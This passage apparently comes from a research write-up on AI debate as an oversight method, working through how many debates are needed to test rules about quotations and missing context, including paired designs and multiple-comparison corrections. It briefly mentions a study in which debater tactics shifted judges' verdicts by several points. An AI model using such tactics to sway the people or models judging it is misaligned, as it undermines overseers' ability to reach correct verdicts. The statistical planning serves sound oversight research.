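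They also suggest looking at a protocol's worst scores, since an average can hide rare but serious failures. In a test of quotation rules, the lowest single score may be mostly due to chance. It would be more reliable to average the scores for each of the three locations of missing context and use the lowest average.

### How many debates the test needs

Judges in the New York University experiment were right in 84% of debates. Suppose a new rule raises this to 90%, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If all debates are independent, the number needed in each condition is

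n = 7.85 × [0.84 × 0.16 + 0.90 × 0.10] / (0.90 − 0.84)² ≈ 490.

The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. Six conditions would require about 2,940 debates. The New York University experiment had 154 human debates. With that many per condition, researchers would detect this improvement about 35% of the time. Model judges start from a lower accuracy, so testing with them takes more debates, about 720 per condition to detect a rise from 76% to 82%.

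Comparing five versions with exact match also creates five chances of a false success. Requiring significance at the 1% level for each comparison is a simple remedy, but it raises the required number from 490 to about 730. Dividing judges among several treatments can leave the individual effects statistically insignificant, as happened in Liu and colleagues' study. Each of their four tactics appeared to shift verdicts by between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but only the combined effect was significant.

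Pairing can reduce the number of debates. Researchers run the same question under both rules and look at the questions on which the verdicts differ. Let b be the share of questions that the judge gets right only under the new rule, and c the share that the judge gets right only under exact match. The number of questions needed is approximately

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

In every row below, the new rule raises accuracy from 84% to 90%.

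| Right only under the new rule | Right only under exact match | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14.4% | 8.4% | 490 |
| 9% | 3% | 250 |
| 7% | 1% | 170 |

In the first row, verdicts are unrelated across the two conditions, so pairing saves nothing. Pairing saves more when the same questions tend to be hard under both rules. Verdicts should be strongly related when context is added to a finished debate, because only the added text differs. Once debaters adapt, they write different arguments and the saving shrinks. Human judges can't approach the same question fresh twice, so a different person also has to judge each version.

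In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human errors often varied between debates on the same question. Researchers testing adapted debaters with human judges should therefore plan for close to 490 questions, and use fewer only if a pilot shows that the verdicts agree more often than chance would predict.

Measuring results separately for each location of the correction requires enough questions of each kind. If a rule raises accuracy from 70% to 85% when the correction is next to the quotation, about 120 independent debates per condition are enough to detect the change in that group. Detecting an improvement from 84% to 90% in each of the three groups would take 490 debates per group, or 1,470 per condition.
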